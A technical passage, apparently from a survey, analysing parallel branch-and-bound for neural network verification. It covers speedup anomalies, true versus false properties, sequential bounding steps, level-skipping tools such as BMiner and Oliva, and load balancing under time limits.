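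Let uᵢ be the number of subproblems that the single worker examined at level i, and vᵢ the smallest number that any parallel search must examine there. The second number consists of the subproblems with bounds below f*, plus at most one more on the way to the solution. Let d be the first level with enough of this unavoidable work for all P workers. If every subproblem takes the same time and the tree is wide enough to keep the workers busy from there on, the speedup can exceed P only if

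(sum of uᵢ − vᵢ over all levels) > (sum of P − vᵢ over the levels before d).

The left side is the work the parallel search might skip, and the right side is the idle time at the top of the tree. For ten workers and a binary tree whose first four levels contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 unavoidable subproblems, the idle time is 9 + 8 + 6 + 2 = 25 steps. A speedup above ten is therefore possible only if the single worker examined more than 25 avoidable subproblems. Quinn and Deo conclude that such speedups are unlikely unless many subproblems have a bound equal to the optimal cost.

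### Breaking ties in a fixed order

Li and Wah mainly object that nearly all of Lai and Sahni's anomalies depend on inconsistent tie-breaking. The smaller group of workers goes through a level from left to right, and the larger group from right to left. Li and Wah instead give each subproblem a path number, which lists the branch taken at every level from the root, and break ties in favour of the smallest number. In the example for Theorem 1, the subproblem that leads to the solution lies to the left of everything under the right child, so with path numbers three workers take it in the third iteration and the slowdown disappears.

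Li and Wah prove that P workers never need more iterations than one worker if the rule for choosing subproblems never gives two open subproblems the same rank and never ranks a subproblem ahead of its parent. Under these conditions, at least one worker in every iteration splits a subproblem that the single worker would also have split. Depth-first, breadth-first and best-first search all meet the conditions if path numbers break ties.

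With a fixed order, depth-first search can still achieve speedups above P, and so can best-first search when many bounds equal f*. The proof compares P workers only with one worker and does not cover the slowdown in Theorem 4, where all bounds differ and there are no ties to break.

Li and Wah assume that the workers move in step. *Asynchronous Parallel Branch and Bound and Anomalies* (De Bruin, Kindervater and Trienekens, 1995) drops this assumption. It ignores communication and shows that, under the same two conditions, the parallel search takes no longer than a single-worker search on the slowest machine plus the time that machine needs for one subproblem. This guarantee is weak if one machine is much slower than the others.

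De Bruin and colleagues found that adding a slower machine can increase the running time. They tested the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. On a 50-city instance, two equally fast workstations took between 0.82 and 0.85 minutes over repeated runs. With a slower machine added, the time ranged from 0.92 to 1.70 minutes. On a 75-city instance, adding the slow machine reduced the fastest time from 29.65 to 26.78 minutes. They explain that the larger instance had enough useful subproblems for every machine, while on the smaller one the slow machine sometimes held a subproblem whose result the others needed.

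The same asynchronous program can also take different amounts of time on the same query. Trienekens calls this a fluctuation anomaly and gives an example with two workers, one four times as fast as the other. The search ends after four units of time if the fast worker happens to get the subproblem that contains the solution, and after ten if the slow worker gets it.

### Lai and Sahni's simulations

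Lai and Sahni simulated parallel searches on random instances to find out how often anomalies occur. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of objects that fits within a weight limit. They used 100 knapsack instances with 50 objects, 60 with 100 objects, and 45 travelling salesperson instances with 20 cities. Each cell gives the average number of iterations, followed by the average speedup.

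| Workers | Knapsack, 50 objects | Knapsack, 100 objects | Travelling salesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 (1.00) | 2,814 (1.00) | 3,974 (1.00) |
| 16 | 56 (5.97) | 232 (10.58) | 252 (15.26) |
| 64 | 50 (7.23) | 126 (19.35) | 68 (51.13) |
| 512 | 50 (7.26) | 100 (27.06) | 19 (177.46) |
| 1,024 | 50 (7.26) | 100 (27.68) | not tested |

The knapsack runs level off at 50 and 100 iterations, the depths of their trees. Each level decides whether to include one object, and the levels must be decided in order however many workers there are, which is the span limit described earlier. The travelling salesperson tree is shallow and wide. Its paths begin with three cities and gain one per level, so it has about 18 levels, and a run with 512 workers already takes close to the minimum number of iterations.

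Lai and Sahni concluded that speedup stays close to P only up to about 16 workers. Li and Wah disagreed, arguing that speedup may stay nearly proportional to P for many workers. The simulations are compatible with Li and Wah's view, since the travelling salesperson runs still reached a speedup of 51 on 64 workers.

Anomalies were rare. Lai and Sahni found none in the 50-object knapsack instances or the travelling salesperson instances. In six of the 60 larger knapsack instances, doubling the workers at some point more than halved the number of iterations. One of the six also slowed down when workers were added:

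| Workers | Iterations | Speedup over one worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,510 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 513 | 14.64 |
| 4 | 3,346 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 1,174 | 6.40 |
| 16 | 527 | 14.25 |
| 32 | 552 | 13.61 |

Going from two workers to four increased the number of iterations more than sixfold. The parallel method would have looked extraordinary in a test with only one and two workers, but mediocre in a test with only one and four.

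### What changes between true and false properties

The optimisation results carry over to verification by a short derivation. For a true property, the tree is the same whatever order the subproblems are processed in, provided that the bound and the split for each subproblem depend only on that subproblem, as the first section showed. The workers must then process every subproblem in the tree, so the speedup from P workers cannot exceed P. If all steps take the same time, P workers also cannot be slower than one, because they complete at least one subproblem per step.

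Moving from P workers to a larger number Q can still cause a slowdown if the workers spend time on short branches and leave a long one until last. The bounds from the first section limit the damage. Since W/P and D are both at most T(P),

T(Q) ≤ W/Q + D ≤ (P/Q + 1) · T(P),

so the slowdown is always less than twofold, provided no worker idles while a subproblem is open.

If a property is false, a counterexample in one subproblem is enough to end the search. Suppose a depth-first verifier bounds the root, then the 999 subproblems of the left subtree, which contain no counterexample, and then the right child, where it finds one. A single worker takes 1,001 steps. Two workers bound both children in the second step, so the speedup is about 500.

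Adding a worker can cause a large slowdown when the verifier ranks some subproblems ahead of their parents. Suppose the root has children A and B, and A's child A₁ contains the counterexample. The verifier ranks A first, then B's 1,000 descendants, then A₁, and B last. One worker finishes in three steps by bounding the root, A and A₁, because B's descendants do not exist until the verifier splits B. Two workers bound A and B together in the second step. They then process B's descendants two at a time for 500 steps and reach A₁ in step 503. This ranking has no ties, but it violates Li and Wah's condition on parents.

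Breadth-first search from a strict first-in, first-out queue avoids both anomalies. If the workers take subproblems in batches and add the children in the order of their parents, the search processes subproblems in the same order for any P. Finding a counterexample at position q then takes between q/P and q steps. However, breadth-first search doesn't use information about where a counterexample might be.

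Anomalies may also be more common for false properties than they were in the simulations. Lai and Sahni's searches had to find an optimal solution and prove that none was better, so they had to explore much of the tree. A verifier can stop at any counterexample, however small the violation. Li and Wah also found that anomalies were more frequent in depth-first searches that accept an approximate solution than in best-first searches for an exact one.

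### When the order changes the tree

The limit for true properties holds only if the search tree is the same whatever order its subproblems are processed in. More generally, Trienekens says that two runs are comparable only if each rule uses local information. In a verifier, this means the bound and split for a subproblem may depend on the network, the property and the subproblem's own restrictions, but not on anything that happened elsewhere in the search. This condition can fail in at least three ways.

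Time limits make the search tree depend on the machine's speed. A parallel verifier may give a core a fixed time for each subproblem and split the subproblem again if the time runs out. A core that shares memory with 31 other busy cores runs more slowly, so it may split a subproblem that it would have solved in time if the other cores were idle. The tree then grows with the number of workers, even for a true property.

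Cuts and other facts learned in one part of the search can shrink the tree elsewhere. If a second worker learns a useful cut early, the first may avoid thousands of subproblems that a single worker would have processed before learning it. The speedup can then exceed P on a true property.

On a GPU, the bound for a subproblem may depend on the rest of its batch. For example, a verifier may tune the slopes for all subproblems in a batch together and stop when most of them have closed. If a subproblem needed a few more rounds of tuning, it stays open and the verifier has to split it, although it might have closed in a different batch. Rounding errors can also vary with batch size, which can change which of two neurons with nearly equal scores the verifier splits. These effects can increase or reduce the number of subproblems.

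The speedup from P workers is limited to P only if the verifier closes the same set of subproblems regardless of the number of workers. Comparing the search trees from runs with one worker and with 64 would test this. If the sets match, any change in running time comes from scheduling and hardware.

### Experiments on exploration order

Two studies from 2025 changed the exploration order without adding workers. They therefore show how much order matters on its own. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, compared breadth-first search with ABONN, a tool that looks first where a counterexample seems most likely. Both used the same bounding methods and the same rule for choosing neurons. ABONN gives each open subproblem the score

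λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/pₘᵢₙ,

where K is the number of neurons in the network, p is the subproblem's negative lower bound and pₘᵢₙ is the lowest such bound. Deeper subproblems score higher because their relaxations contain less error, so a negative bound is more likely to be real. ABONN combines the scores with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also visits neglected branches in case the scores mislead.

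This kind of score can rank a subproblem ahead of its parent. With λ = 0.5 and the 6,756 neurons of the CIFAR-10 Deep network, one more level adds less than 0.0001 to the score, so a child outranks its parent only if the split hardly improves the bound. Some splits don't improve it at all, as in the two-neuron example from the first section, where the lower bound stayed at −0.5 after the verifier fixed a in its active state. A parallel verifier that ranked subproblems by this score alone would therefore lack Li and Wah's guarantee against slowdowns.

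With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, ABONN solved 106 of 115 queries on the CIFAR-10 Base network, while breadth-first search solved 27. On the Deep network, ABONN solved 67 of 120 and breadth-first search solved 23. On the two MNIST networks, ABONN solved slightly fewer queries than breadth-first search.

Fukuda and colleagues also reported results separately for true and false properties on two networks. On a small MNIST network, ABONN was faster on false properties and about equally fast on true ones, as the derivation predicts. On CIFAR-10 Deep, it was also faster on true properties, which surprised them. They suggest that the new order led the splitting rule to choose better neurons. If so, the tree depended on the order, although they describe the rule as using only the neurons already fixed in the subproblem. The evidence is indirect because they compared running times rather than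 numbers of subproblems.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same group, used nearly the same score in a tool called Oliva. One version of Oliva always follows the highest score, while the other uses simulated annealing, which makes many random choices early in the search and fewer later. On false properties, Oliva was about 2.5 times as fast as breadth-first search at the median on the CIFAR-10 Base network and about 3 times as fast on Deep. On true properties, the running times were generally about equal.

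For the greedy version of Oliva, the ratio of breadth-first time to Oliva's time ranged from 0.02 to 80.97 over all queries, with a median of 2.21 and a mean of 7.27. At the low end, Oliva took 50 times as long as breadth-first search on a query. If the tree was the same in both orders, a slowdown this large would suggest that the property was false and breadth-first search happened to reach a counterexample early.

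Oliva also solved far more queries than breadth-first search on the CIFAR-10 networks. On Base, for example, it solved 154 of 173 queries, compared with 42 for breadth-first search. Since the search order made little difference for true properties, most of the additional queries it solved presumably involved false ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran the random version five times on each query with different random choices, and some runs found counterexamples that ABONN missed. Five parallel workers could also make these runs at the same time and stop when one finds a counterexample. On a true property, however, all five would build the same tree, and the extra workers would save no time.

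### How to report a speedup

Speedups on true and false properties should be reported separately. On a true property with a fixed tree, the speedup measures how well the verifier keeps its workers busy, and it cannot exceed the number of workers, P. On a false property, it also depends on how soon a worker happens to find a counterexample. A single average over both mainly reflects how many false properties the benchmark contains.

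Even among false properties, the average speedup depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a tree has two halves of 1,000 subproblems each, and the counterexample is equally likely to be anywhere. One worker searches the left half first, while two workers take one half each. If the counterexample is in the left half, the second worker saves no time. If it is early in the right half, the speedup may be in the hundreds. The average of the individual speedups is about 4.7, but two workers only halve the total time over many such queries.

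It is therefore safer to report total time with one worker divided by total time with P workers, preferably alongside the median and full range of individual speedups. Averaging individual speedups can also give a lower figure than dividing totals. Lai and Sahni's 177 is an average of individual speedups, while dividing their average iteration counts gives about 209.

A speedup above P is also a reason to check the single-worker baseline. One worker can imitate P workers by doing one step for each in turn, which takes at most P times as long as the parallel run if switching takes no time. In the example with a speedup of 500, a single worker that alternated between the two sides would have finished in three steps. The baseline took 1,001 steps because of its poor search order, and a better order would give most of the apparent gain without a second processor.

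For this reason, a report should give the search order, the tie-breaking rule, the number of subproblems and the running time. For asynchronous verifiers, it should include the fastest and slowest of several runs, as de Bruin and colleagues do. Results for several values of P also help, since those for Lai and Sahni's most erratic instance are very different with two workers than with four.

Tables of speedups should report time-outs in a separate column. If one worker reaches the 1,000-second limit and 16 workers finish in 50 seconds, the speedup is at least 20, but its exact value is unknown. Many of Oliva's largest ratios occur on queries where breadth-first search took about 1,000 seconds. Leaving out such queries would remove the hardest searches, and counting each time-out as exactly 1,000 seconds would understate the speedup.

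## Steps that must run in sequence when bounds are tightened

So far the span D has counted each subproblem as one step. But bounding a subproblem takes many smaller steps, most of which need the result of the previous one. A bounding pass moves through the network one layer at a time. The verifier repeats the pass to tune the bound, and it normally finishes these passes for a parent before it creates the children. Extra workers let it handle more subproblems in each step, but they don't let it start the next step sooner.

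### From one layer to the next

To enclose an unstable ReLU between two lines, the verifier needs the range of the neuron's input, and that range depends on the lines in earlier layers. Suppose we add a second hidden layer to the two-neuron example, with one neuron c = ReLU(a + b − 1). The linear relaxation of a and b gives a + b ≤ 3, so the input z of c lies between −1 and 2 and its upper line is 2(z + 1)/3. Interval arithmetic gives only a + b ≤ 4, which raises the upper line to 3(z + 1)/4. With either method, the verifier must finish with a and b before it can compute the line for c.

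Neurons in the same layer do not feed into each other, so a verifier can bound all of them at once. Successive layers have to wait. To bound layer i, CROWN starts from that layer's weights, substitutes the lines of layer i − 1, then those of layer i − 2, and so on back to the input. If we call each substitution a layer step, layer i takes i − 1 of them. The first layer takes none, because its neurons receive linear functions of the input. With L layers, counting the output as the last, the total is

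0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1) = L(L − 1)/2.

These passes cannot overlap, because the pass for layer i begins with the lines of layer i − 1, which the previous pass determines. A network with 6 layers needs 15 layer steps in sequence, and one with 50 layers needs 1,225.

Control problems lengthen the chain further. Akinwande and colleagues verify a controller together with the system it steers by linking one copy of both for each time step. Over ten time steps, a four-layer controller becomes a chain of 40 layers, not counting the system's dynamics, and computing all the bounds takes 780 layer steps. Bounding each time step separately would take only 60, but it would lose the correlations between time steps.

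Other methods bound the layers in fewer sequential steps. Interval arithmetic needs only one sweep through the network, but its bounds are much looser. A verifier can also give each ReLU's lower line the same slope as its upper line. Each ReLU output is then a multiple of its input plus an error from a known interval, so one multiplication turns the coefficients for layer i − 1 into those for layer i. This takes L − 1 layer steps in total, but the verifier has to store coefficients for all earlier errors and can no longer tune the slopes. CROWN cannot use this shortcut because it picks the upper or lower line by the sign of each coefficient, and the signs differ from one pass to the next.

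### From one gradient step to the next

α-CROWN runs a bounding pass, calculates how the bound would change with each slope α, adjusts the slopes and runs the pass again. In β-CROWN, the multipliers β for the split conditions change along with the slopes.

An example with a single multiplier shows the dependence. Suppose a subproblem has the split condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and the linear lower bound 0.5 − x₁ − x₂, whose minimum over the input box is −1.5. Adding β(x₁ + x₂) keeps the bound valid for any β ≥ 0, because the added term is never positive in the subproblem. For β up to 1, the minimum over the box becomes 0.5 − 2(1 − β). This rises by 2 per unit of β, so each gradient step with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.2 to β. Four steps raise the minimum from −1.5 to −1.1, −0.7, −0.3 and finally 0.1, which closes the subproblem.

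In this example the rate of improvement is constant, and the verifier could have jumped straight to β = 1. Verifying a real network may involve thousands of slopes and multipliers, and the best direction for one depends on the current values of the others. Extra workers could try several step sizes at once, but they would all have to start from the latest result.

After the bounding pass in each gradient step, the verifier computes the gradient by going through the same operations in reverse, which roughly doubles the number of layer steps.

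The verifier can stop tuning at any time, since every α between 0 and 1 and every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. Fewer gradient steps leave looser bounds and therefore a deeper tree, and whether this is faster overall depends on the number of workers, P. Suppose that the search builds a full binary tree with 10 levels when it takes 20 gradient steps per subproblem, and one with 14 levels when it takes 5. The first search takes 20,460 gradient steps in total (W), and its longest chain of sequential steps (D) is 200. The second takes 81,915 steps, but its longest chain is only 70. If we estimate the running time as W/P + D, the first search is faster with fewer than about 470 workers and the second is faster with more. A setting tuned on one small GPU may therefore be a poor choice for a large cluster.

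### From parent to child

The verifier creates a child subproblem only after the parent's bound fails to prove the property, and it often needs that bound to choose the split. For example, the scoring rule of Li and colleagues uses the bound's coefficients and the point where the bound is lowest.

Both are by-products of the bounding pass, so the rule adds little to the chain of sequential steps. Li and colleagues considered using a linear program to find a more accurate point, but rejected this because linear programming solvers usually run on the CPU, and a GPU that bounds thousands of subproblems at once would have to wait for them. If each program took 50 milliseconds and 1,000 of them were split across 16 cores, the GPU would wait about three seconds at every level of the tree.

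Trial splits also lengthen the chain, since the verifier must bound the candidates before it can create the real children. The published times do not show this delay separately. On the CIFAR-10 Deep network, the median time was 10.3 seconds with the trial-based rule FSB and 7.0 seconds with the rule of Li and colleagues, but the median number of branches was zero with both, so trial splits are unlikely to explain the difference.

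### The minimum time

Because these chains are nested, their lengths multiply. D is still the number of subproblems on the longest path. Let G be the number of gradient steps per subproblem, s the number of layer steps per gradient step, and τ the time for one layer step. Then no number of workers can finish the tree in less than

T = D · G · s · τ.

This lower limit on the time in seconds is similar to the one in Lai and Sahni's knapsack runs, where the number of iterations stopped falling once it reached the depth of the search tree.

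Ren and colleagues list the CIFAR-10 Deep network, for example, as having four convolutional and two linear layers, so L = 6. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) covers both keeping the intermediate layers' bounds fixed while optimising the output bound and optimising them as well. With fixed intermediate bounds, a gradient step of β-CROWN on this network takes 5 layer steps for the bound and about 5 for the gradient. If the verifier recomputes every layer's bounds, a gradient step takes about 15 layer steps for each.

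The remaining values are assumptions: 20 gradient steps per subproblem, one millisecond per layer step, and 40 splits on the longest path, which makes 41 subproblems. Forty is the upper end of the highest range of path lengths in a table by Ren and colleagues, but that range may be for a different network.

| Bounding method | Subproblems on the path | Gradient steps | Layer steps in each | Minimum time |
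|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate bounds fixed | 41 | 20 | 10 | 8.2 s |
| All bounds recomputed | 41 | 20 | 30 | 24.6 s |
| Intermediate bounds fixed, no tuning | 41 | none, a single pass | 5 | 0.2 s |

The last row still assumes a path of 41 subproblems, although the path would probably be longer without tuning. The figures in the first two rows may be too high, because a verifier can stop tuning as soon as a bound turns positive. But the bounds for subproblems above the end of the path never turn positive, so those subproblems may well use all 20 steps.

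*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes bounding tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU, but the GPU still has to take these steps in order. If a tree has 10,000 subproblems on 41 levels, an average level has 244, so a GPU with room for 10,000 would use about 2% of its capacity.

A faster processor reduces τ. Dividing each layer among several GPUs can also reduce it, although some ways of dividing them loosen the bounds. The depth D depends on the quality of the bounds and splits, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the cutting planes in BICCOS reduce it.

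### The same dependence in linear programs

Some verifiers tighten the range of each neuron's input by solving two linear programs, one that minimises the input and one that maximises it. Both programs use the linear bounds on earlier layers' activations as constraints. All the programs for one layer can run at once, but the next layer's programs must wait because their constraints depend on the results.

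Shmuel and Katz tested several networks, including two labeled 8 × 100 and 14 × 28. If these labels stand for layers and neurons per layer, tightening every neuron once takes 1,600 linear programs on the first network and 784 on the second. Each round of tightening can use at most 200 workers on the first network and 56 on the second. With at least 200 workers, the smaller network would take longer if all the programs took the same time, because it needs 14 rounds, one per layer, while the larger one needs 8.

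Shmuel and Katz's method sweeps through the network in both directions. The forward sweep uses constraints from the current and earlier layers, and the backward sweep uses those from the current and later layers. The method repeats both sweeps up to ten times, stopping early if a repetition changes nothing, so the 14-layer network could need up to 280 rounds.

Their multi-neuron bounds must also be computed in sequence, because the optimiser uses the bounds it has already found to compute the next one. Covering two neurons takes 8 such bounds, and covering three takes 40. Even this was too much computation to repeat at every node, so they compute multi-neuron bounds only at the root and use plain bound propagation below it.

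They also tested a version that covers nearly all neurons, where the number of bounds grows linearly with network size. On networks with piecewise-linear activations, this version solved 40 of 272 queries, while the partial version solved 245. The tests ran on dual-core machines, so the difference mostly reflects total work. But the longer chain of sequential steps would remain on any machine.

MILP-based tightening also has to process layers in order. It can give much tighter ranges because it keeps the exact on-or-off behaviour of earlier neurons. However, each program may need its own search tree, and the slowest neuron in a layer delays the next layer. A time limit for each neuron shortens the wait, and the solver's best bound at that point is still valid. *Beta-CROWN* includes ranges tightened this way only for small networks.

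A verifier can avoid tightening layers in sequence by first computing loose ranges for the whole network and then tightening all the layers at once. The results are valid, but each layer is tightened using the loose ranges of earlier layers, not their improved ones. Repeating the procedure recovers some of the lost tightness, but each repetition adds another round of computation.

Solving each linear program also involves steps that must run in sequence. The classic simplex method moves from one corner of the feasible region to a neighbouring corner with a better objective value. Each move, called a pivot, depends on the corner just reached, so workers can share the arithmetic within a pivot but cannot perform later pivots in advance. For a child subproblem, the solver can start from the parent's final corner, which usually leaves few pivots to do. Interior-point methods typically take some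 tens of larger steps, and the arithmetic in each is easier to divide, but they benefit less from the parent's solution.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) uses gradient-tuned bound propagation on parallel hardware for the bounding step in branch-and-bound, and reports speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time. The gradient steps still run one after another, but each can process a batch of subproblems at once. The comparison is between whole verifiers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the bounding method alone.

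### What P-completeness shows

The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time. The class NC contains those that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of log N, where N is the size of the problem. A problem in P is P-complete if a similarly fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. Linear programming is P-complete, so if it were in NC, P would equal NC, which most complexity theorists doubt.

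The result applies to the linear programs that verifiers solve. Fixing a neuron as inactive adds a linear inequality on its inputs, and the network's weights can be chosen to produce any linear inequality. Even a network with one hidden layer can therefore produce subproblems as hard as general linear programs over a box.

Evaluating a deep network on a single input is also P-complete. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", while 1 − x computes "not x", so a deep enough network can simulate any logic circuit. Finding the output of a circuit is a standard P-complete problem. So unless P = NC, no method can work through the layers of every deep network in a number of steps bounded by a power of log N, even when the input region is a single point.

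None of this rules out large speedups. P-completeness would still allow polynomially many workers to reduce a running time from N³ to √N. It is a worst-case result and has no bearing on a network with six layers, whose evaluation takes only six steps, or on how many pivots or gradient steps a typical subproblem needs. The NP-completeness of verification is a separate obstacle that affects the amount of work in the whole tree. P-completeness concerns the steps that must run in sequence, even when the amount of work is modest.

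### Reusing the root's intermediate bounds

Any bound that holds on the whole input region also holds on every part of it. A verifier can therefore compute the ranges of all neurons at the root, reuse them in every subproblem, and recompute only the output bound. This reduces the layer steps per pass from L(L − 1)/2 to L − 1, a factor of L/2. For a six-layer network the factor is 3, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table.

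Reusing the root's ranges gives looser lines. At the root of the extended example, the input of c ranges from −1 to 2. Once the verifier has fixed a as inactive, the range shrinks to between −1 and 1, and the upper line for c at z = 0 falls from 0.67 to 0.5. A verifier that reuses the root's ranges keeps the higher line and may need another split to compensate. On a six-layer network, reuse shortens the total chain only if the longest path becomes less than three times as long. The extra levels also add subproblems, so a verifier with few workers may lose time well before the path triples in length.

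After splitting a neuron in layer i, the verifier can keep the ranges up to layer i and recompute only the later ones. The split changes the inputs of later layers only, unless the verifier also carries the split condition back to earlier layers. With six layers, the recomputation takes 5 layer steps after a split in layer 5, 12 after a split in layer 3, and all 15 after a split in layer 1.

### Splitting several neurons at once

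A verifier can also split k neurons together and bound all 2ᵏ combinations of their states in one round, without bounding the levels in between. This divides the number of rounds by about k. Bounding all the combinations at the same time takes 2ᵏ workers for each open subproblem, so P workers shorten a single path by a factor of at most about log₂ P.

In the example with 41 subproblems on the longest path, suppose every split immediately closes one child, which gives a tree of 81 subproblems. Splitting ten neurons at a time takes four rounds after the root. If one subproblem stays open after each of the first three rounds and the last round closes everything, the verifier bounds 4,097 subproblems. With at least 1,024 workers, the minimum time falls from 8.2 seconds to 1.0. The work grows about 50-fold, so the method is worthwhile only when most of the workers would otherwise be idle.

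On a balanced tree, splitting several levels at once can reduce the total work, because the verifier skips the nodes between the top and the bottom of each block. With ten splits along every path, the verifier processes 2,047 subproblems if it goes one level at a time, but only 1,025 if it goes directly from the root to the last level.

These figures assume that the splits are as good as before, but the verifier has to choose all ten neurons from one failed bound, without re-ranking the others after the first split. Splitting the first neuron may make others near the top of the list redundant, and different children may need different neurons. If poorer choices lengthen the path, they cancel part of the gain.

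### Skipping levels along a path

BMiner, a tool by Ren and colleagues, shortens the search with far fewer extra subproblems. Bounds usually rise from parent to child, so the bounds along a path are nearly in ascending order, and the verifier only has to find the depth at which they become positive. Ordinary branch-and-bound checks every depth in turn, while BMiner skips depths by fixing several neurons at once and bounding a single combination of their states.

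The exponential version of BMiner tests depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until a bound is positive, then narrows down the depth by repeated halving. If the bound becomes positive at depth 40, it tests 13 subproblems on the path, whereas ordinary search tests 41. The gradient version estimates the depth from the bounds themselves. If the root has bound p₀ and a subproblem at depth t has bound p, a straight line through the two values reaches zero at depth

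t · p₀/(p₀ − p).

For example, a bound of −4 at the root and −3 at depth 10 gives an estimated depth of 40. The tool tests that depth and corrects the estimate.

After finding the right depth, the verifier must still cover the inputs that the path left out. For each neuron on the path, it creates a subproblem that keeps the earlier choices and reverses that neuron's state. These subproblems all become available at once.

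On two sample queries, the gradient version averaged 6.3 and 6.1 bounds for paths of length 16 to 40, and the exponential version averaged 11.2 and 11.0. But only 8 of 104 paths on one query and 367 of 1,959 on the other were long. On paths of length 7 or less, the gradient version needed 6 to 7 bounds, which is little better than checking every depth and sometimes worse.

The gains in running time were correspondingly smaller. Compared with α,β-CROWN, the gradient version reduced the average time by 17 to 18% on four of the five networks and by 29% on the fifth. The largest reduction was 44.7%, but in the worst case it took 16.7% longer because it overshot and had to go back. The exponential version saved about 4% on average. On CIFAR-10 Deep, the gradient version also solved 77 queries within the time limit, six more than α,β-CROWN.

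Bounds do not always rise along a path, because α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes again after each split and may end up with a worse bound. On the larger MNIST network, 72% of paths had no drop, compared with at least 97% on the other four networks. A drop can lead to deeper splitting than necessary and more subproblems, but the proof remains valid because BMiner closes a subproblem only when that subproblem's own bound is positive.

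These tests ran on eight CPU cores, and Ren and colleagues leave GPU parallelisation to future work. With many workers, the effect on the number of bounds computed in sequence would depend on the shape of the tree. If every split immediately closes one child and BMiner follows the child that stays open, a path with 40 splits needs about 7 bounds in sequence, including one for the reversed subproblems, instead of 41. If BMiner follows the child that closes each time, it finds a positive bound one level down, starts again from the other child and needs nearly twice as many bounds in sequence as ordinary search. A balanced tree also needs more bounds in sequence than ordinary search, because some leaves are reached only after several reversals, each of which starts a new search.

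A GPU could avoid most of the remaining sequential steps by bounding all 41 subproblems on a path and their 40 reversed counterparts in a single batch of 81. But the verifier would have to choose the 40 neurons in advance and guess which state of each one leaves the harder subproblem.

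## Uneven subproblems, repeated work and facts that are not shared

Sequential steps limit the speedup once there are more workers than open subproblems. But even with plenty of subproblems, P workers rarely finish P times as fast as one, because some wait while others finish and some repeat a proof that another worker has already found.

### Waiting for work

With many workers, the idle time near the root adds up. If every split leaves two open children and every subproblem takes one step, 1,024 workers need ten steps before all of them are busy, and their idle time by then totals 9,217 steps. That is less than 1% of the work in a tree of a million subproblems, but about 92% of the work in a tree of 10,000. Wu and colleagues shorten this phase by dividing the query into as many subproblems as there are cores before any solver starts.

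*Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) calls this phase ramp-up and its counterpart at the end ramp-down. Ramp-up has more than one definition, so published figures may not be comparable. Suppose every subproblem takes 10 seconds and four workers start at 0, 10, 20 and 20 seconds. The ramp-up time is 20 seconds if it is defined as the time until all workers are busy, and 50 seconds if it is defined as the sum of their waits.

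Idle time in the middle of a run is harder to measure. A common substitute is the number of subproblems processed per second, but this can fall even when no worker is idle, because adding workers may change the search so that each subproblem takes longer.

At the end of a search, one hard subproblem can keep a single worker busy while the others have nothing to do. Wu and colleagues give an example with two ways of splitting the same query between two workers:

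| Neuron to split | Time for each subproblem | Total work | Time with two workers | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU₁ | 10 s and 300 s | 310 s | 300 s | 1.03 | 52% |
| ReLU₂ | 150 s and 160 s | 310 s | 160 s | 1.94 | 97% |

After the uneven split, even a hundred workers would need 300 seconds unless the verifier split the hard subproblem again.

Wu and colleagues look for balanced splits using a score called polarity, which is (l + u)/(u − l) for a neuron whose input ranges from l to u. A range from −1 to 9 has polarity 0.8. Fixing that neuron as inactive leaves only the range from −1 to 0, so the inactive child is probably much easier than the active one. The verifier therefore picks a neuron with polarity near zero. It considers only the first 5% of unstable neurons, because more of the network depends on the early layers. Polarity near zero does not guarantee a balanced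 split. Both neurons in the two-neuron example from the first section have polarity zero, yet splitting neuron a closed one child immediately and left the other as hard as the root.

The verifier can also remove lopsided splits before the search. It fixes each neuron in its easier state and gives the solver two seconds to prove that no counterexample exists there. If the solver succeeds, the neuron must be in its other state, so the verifier never has to split it. The attempts are independent, so one pass over 300 neurons, which takes at most 600 seconds of work, can finish in about 19 seconds on 32 cores. In tests with 32 cores, longer attempts settled more neurons, but beyond eight seconds per neuron they no longer reduced the total time.

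Another remedy is to create many more subproblems than workers. If idle workers take the next subproblem from a queue, the running time is at most W/P plus the time for the longest subproblem, by an argument similar to the one for the span. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (Gent, McCreesh and colleagues, 2018) cites a recommendation of 30 subproblems per worker. With that many, a last subproblem of average length adds at most about 3% to the running time, but one that takes 30 times the average can nearly double it.

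*Para-B&B* (2026), which presents a parallel solver for mixed-integer programs, reports that with eight threads, the share of time spent idle ranged from 18.5% to 56.6% and averaged 34.7%. At that average, eight threads do as much work as 5.2 fully busy ones. Deterministic solvers like this one usually have to synchronise their threads, so idle time may be lower in a verifier whose workers run independently.

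### Time limits and the work they discard

A verifier cannot predict which subproblems will be hard. Wu and colleagues therefore give each call to the solver a time limit. If a call times out, the verifier splits its subproblem into N parts and multiplies the limit by F. In most of their experiments, N is 4 and F is 1.5. This breaks up hard subproblems that would otherwise delay the search, but the solver starts from scratch on each part, so the work of the timed-out call is lost.

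For a true property, Wu and colleagues prove that fewer than 1/N of the calls time out. Their proof counts the edges of the search tree, but it is also possible to count the calls directly. Suppose the verifier starts with N₀ subproblems and t calls time out in total. Each time-out creates N new calls, and for a true property the verifier must make all of them. The total number of calls is therefore N₀ + Nt, and the fraction that time out is

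t/(N₀ + Nt) < 1/N.

With four-way splits, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out, though the fraction can be higher if the property is false. For example, if the first call times out and the second finds a counterexample in one of the four parts, half of the calls made have timed out.

A bound on the number of calls does not limit the time lost, because a call that times out uses its whole time limit, while a successful call may finish almost at once. Suppose eight subproblems each time out after 30 seconds and are then split into 32 parts in total, each of which takes one second. The 8 calls that time out are a fifth of the 40 calls, but they take 240 of the 272 seconds.

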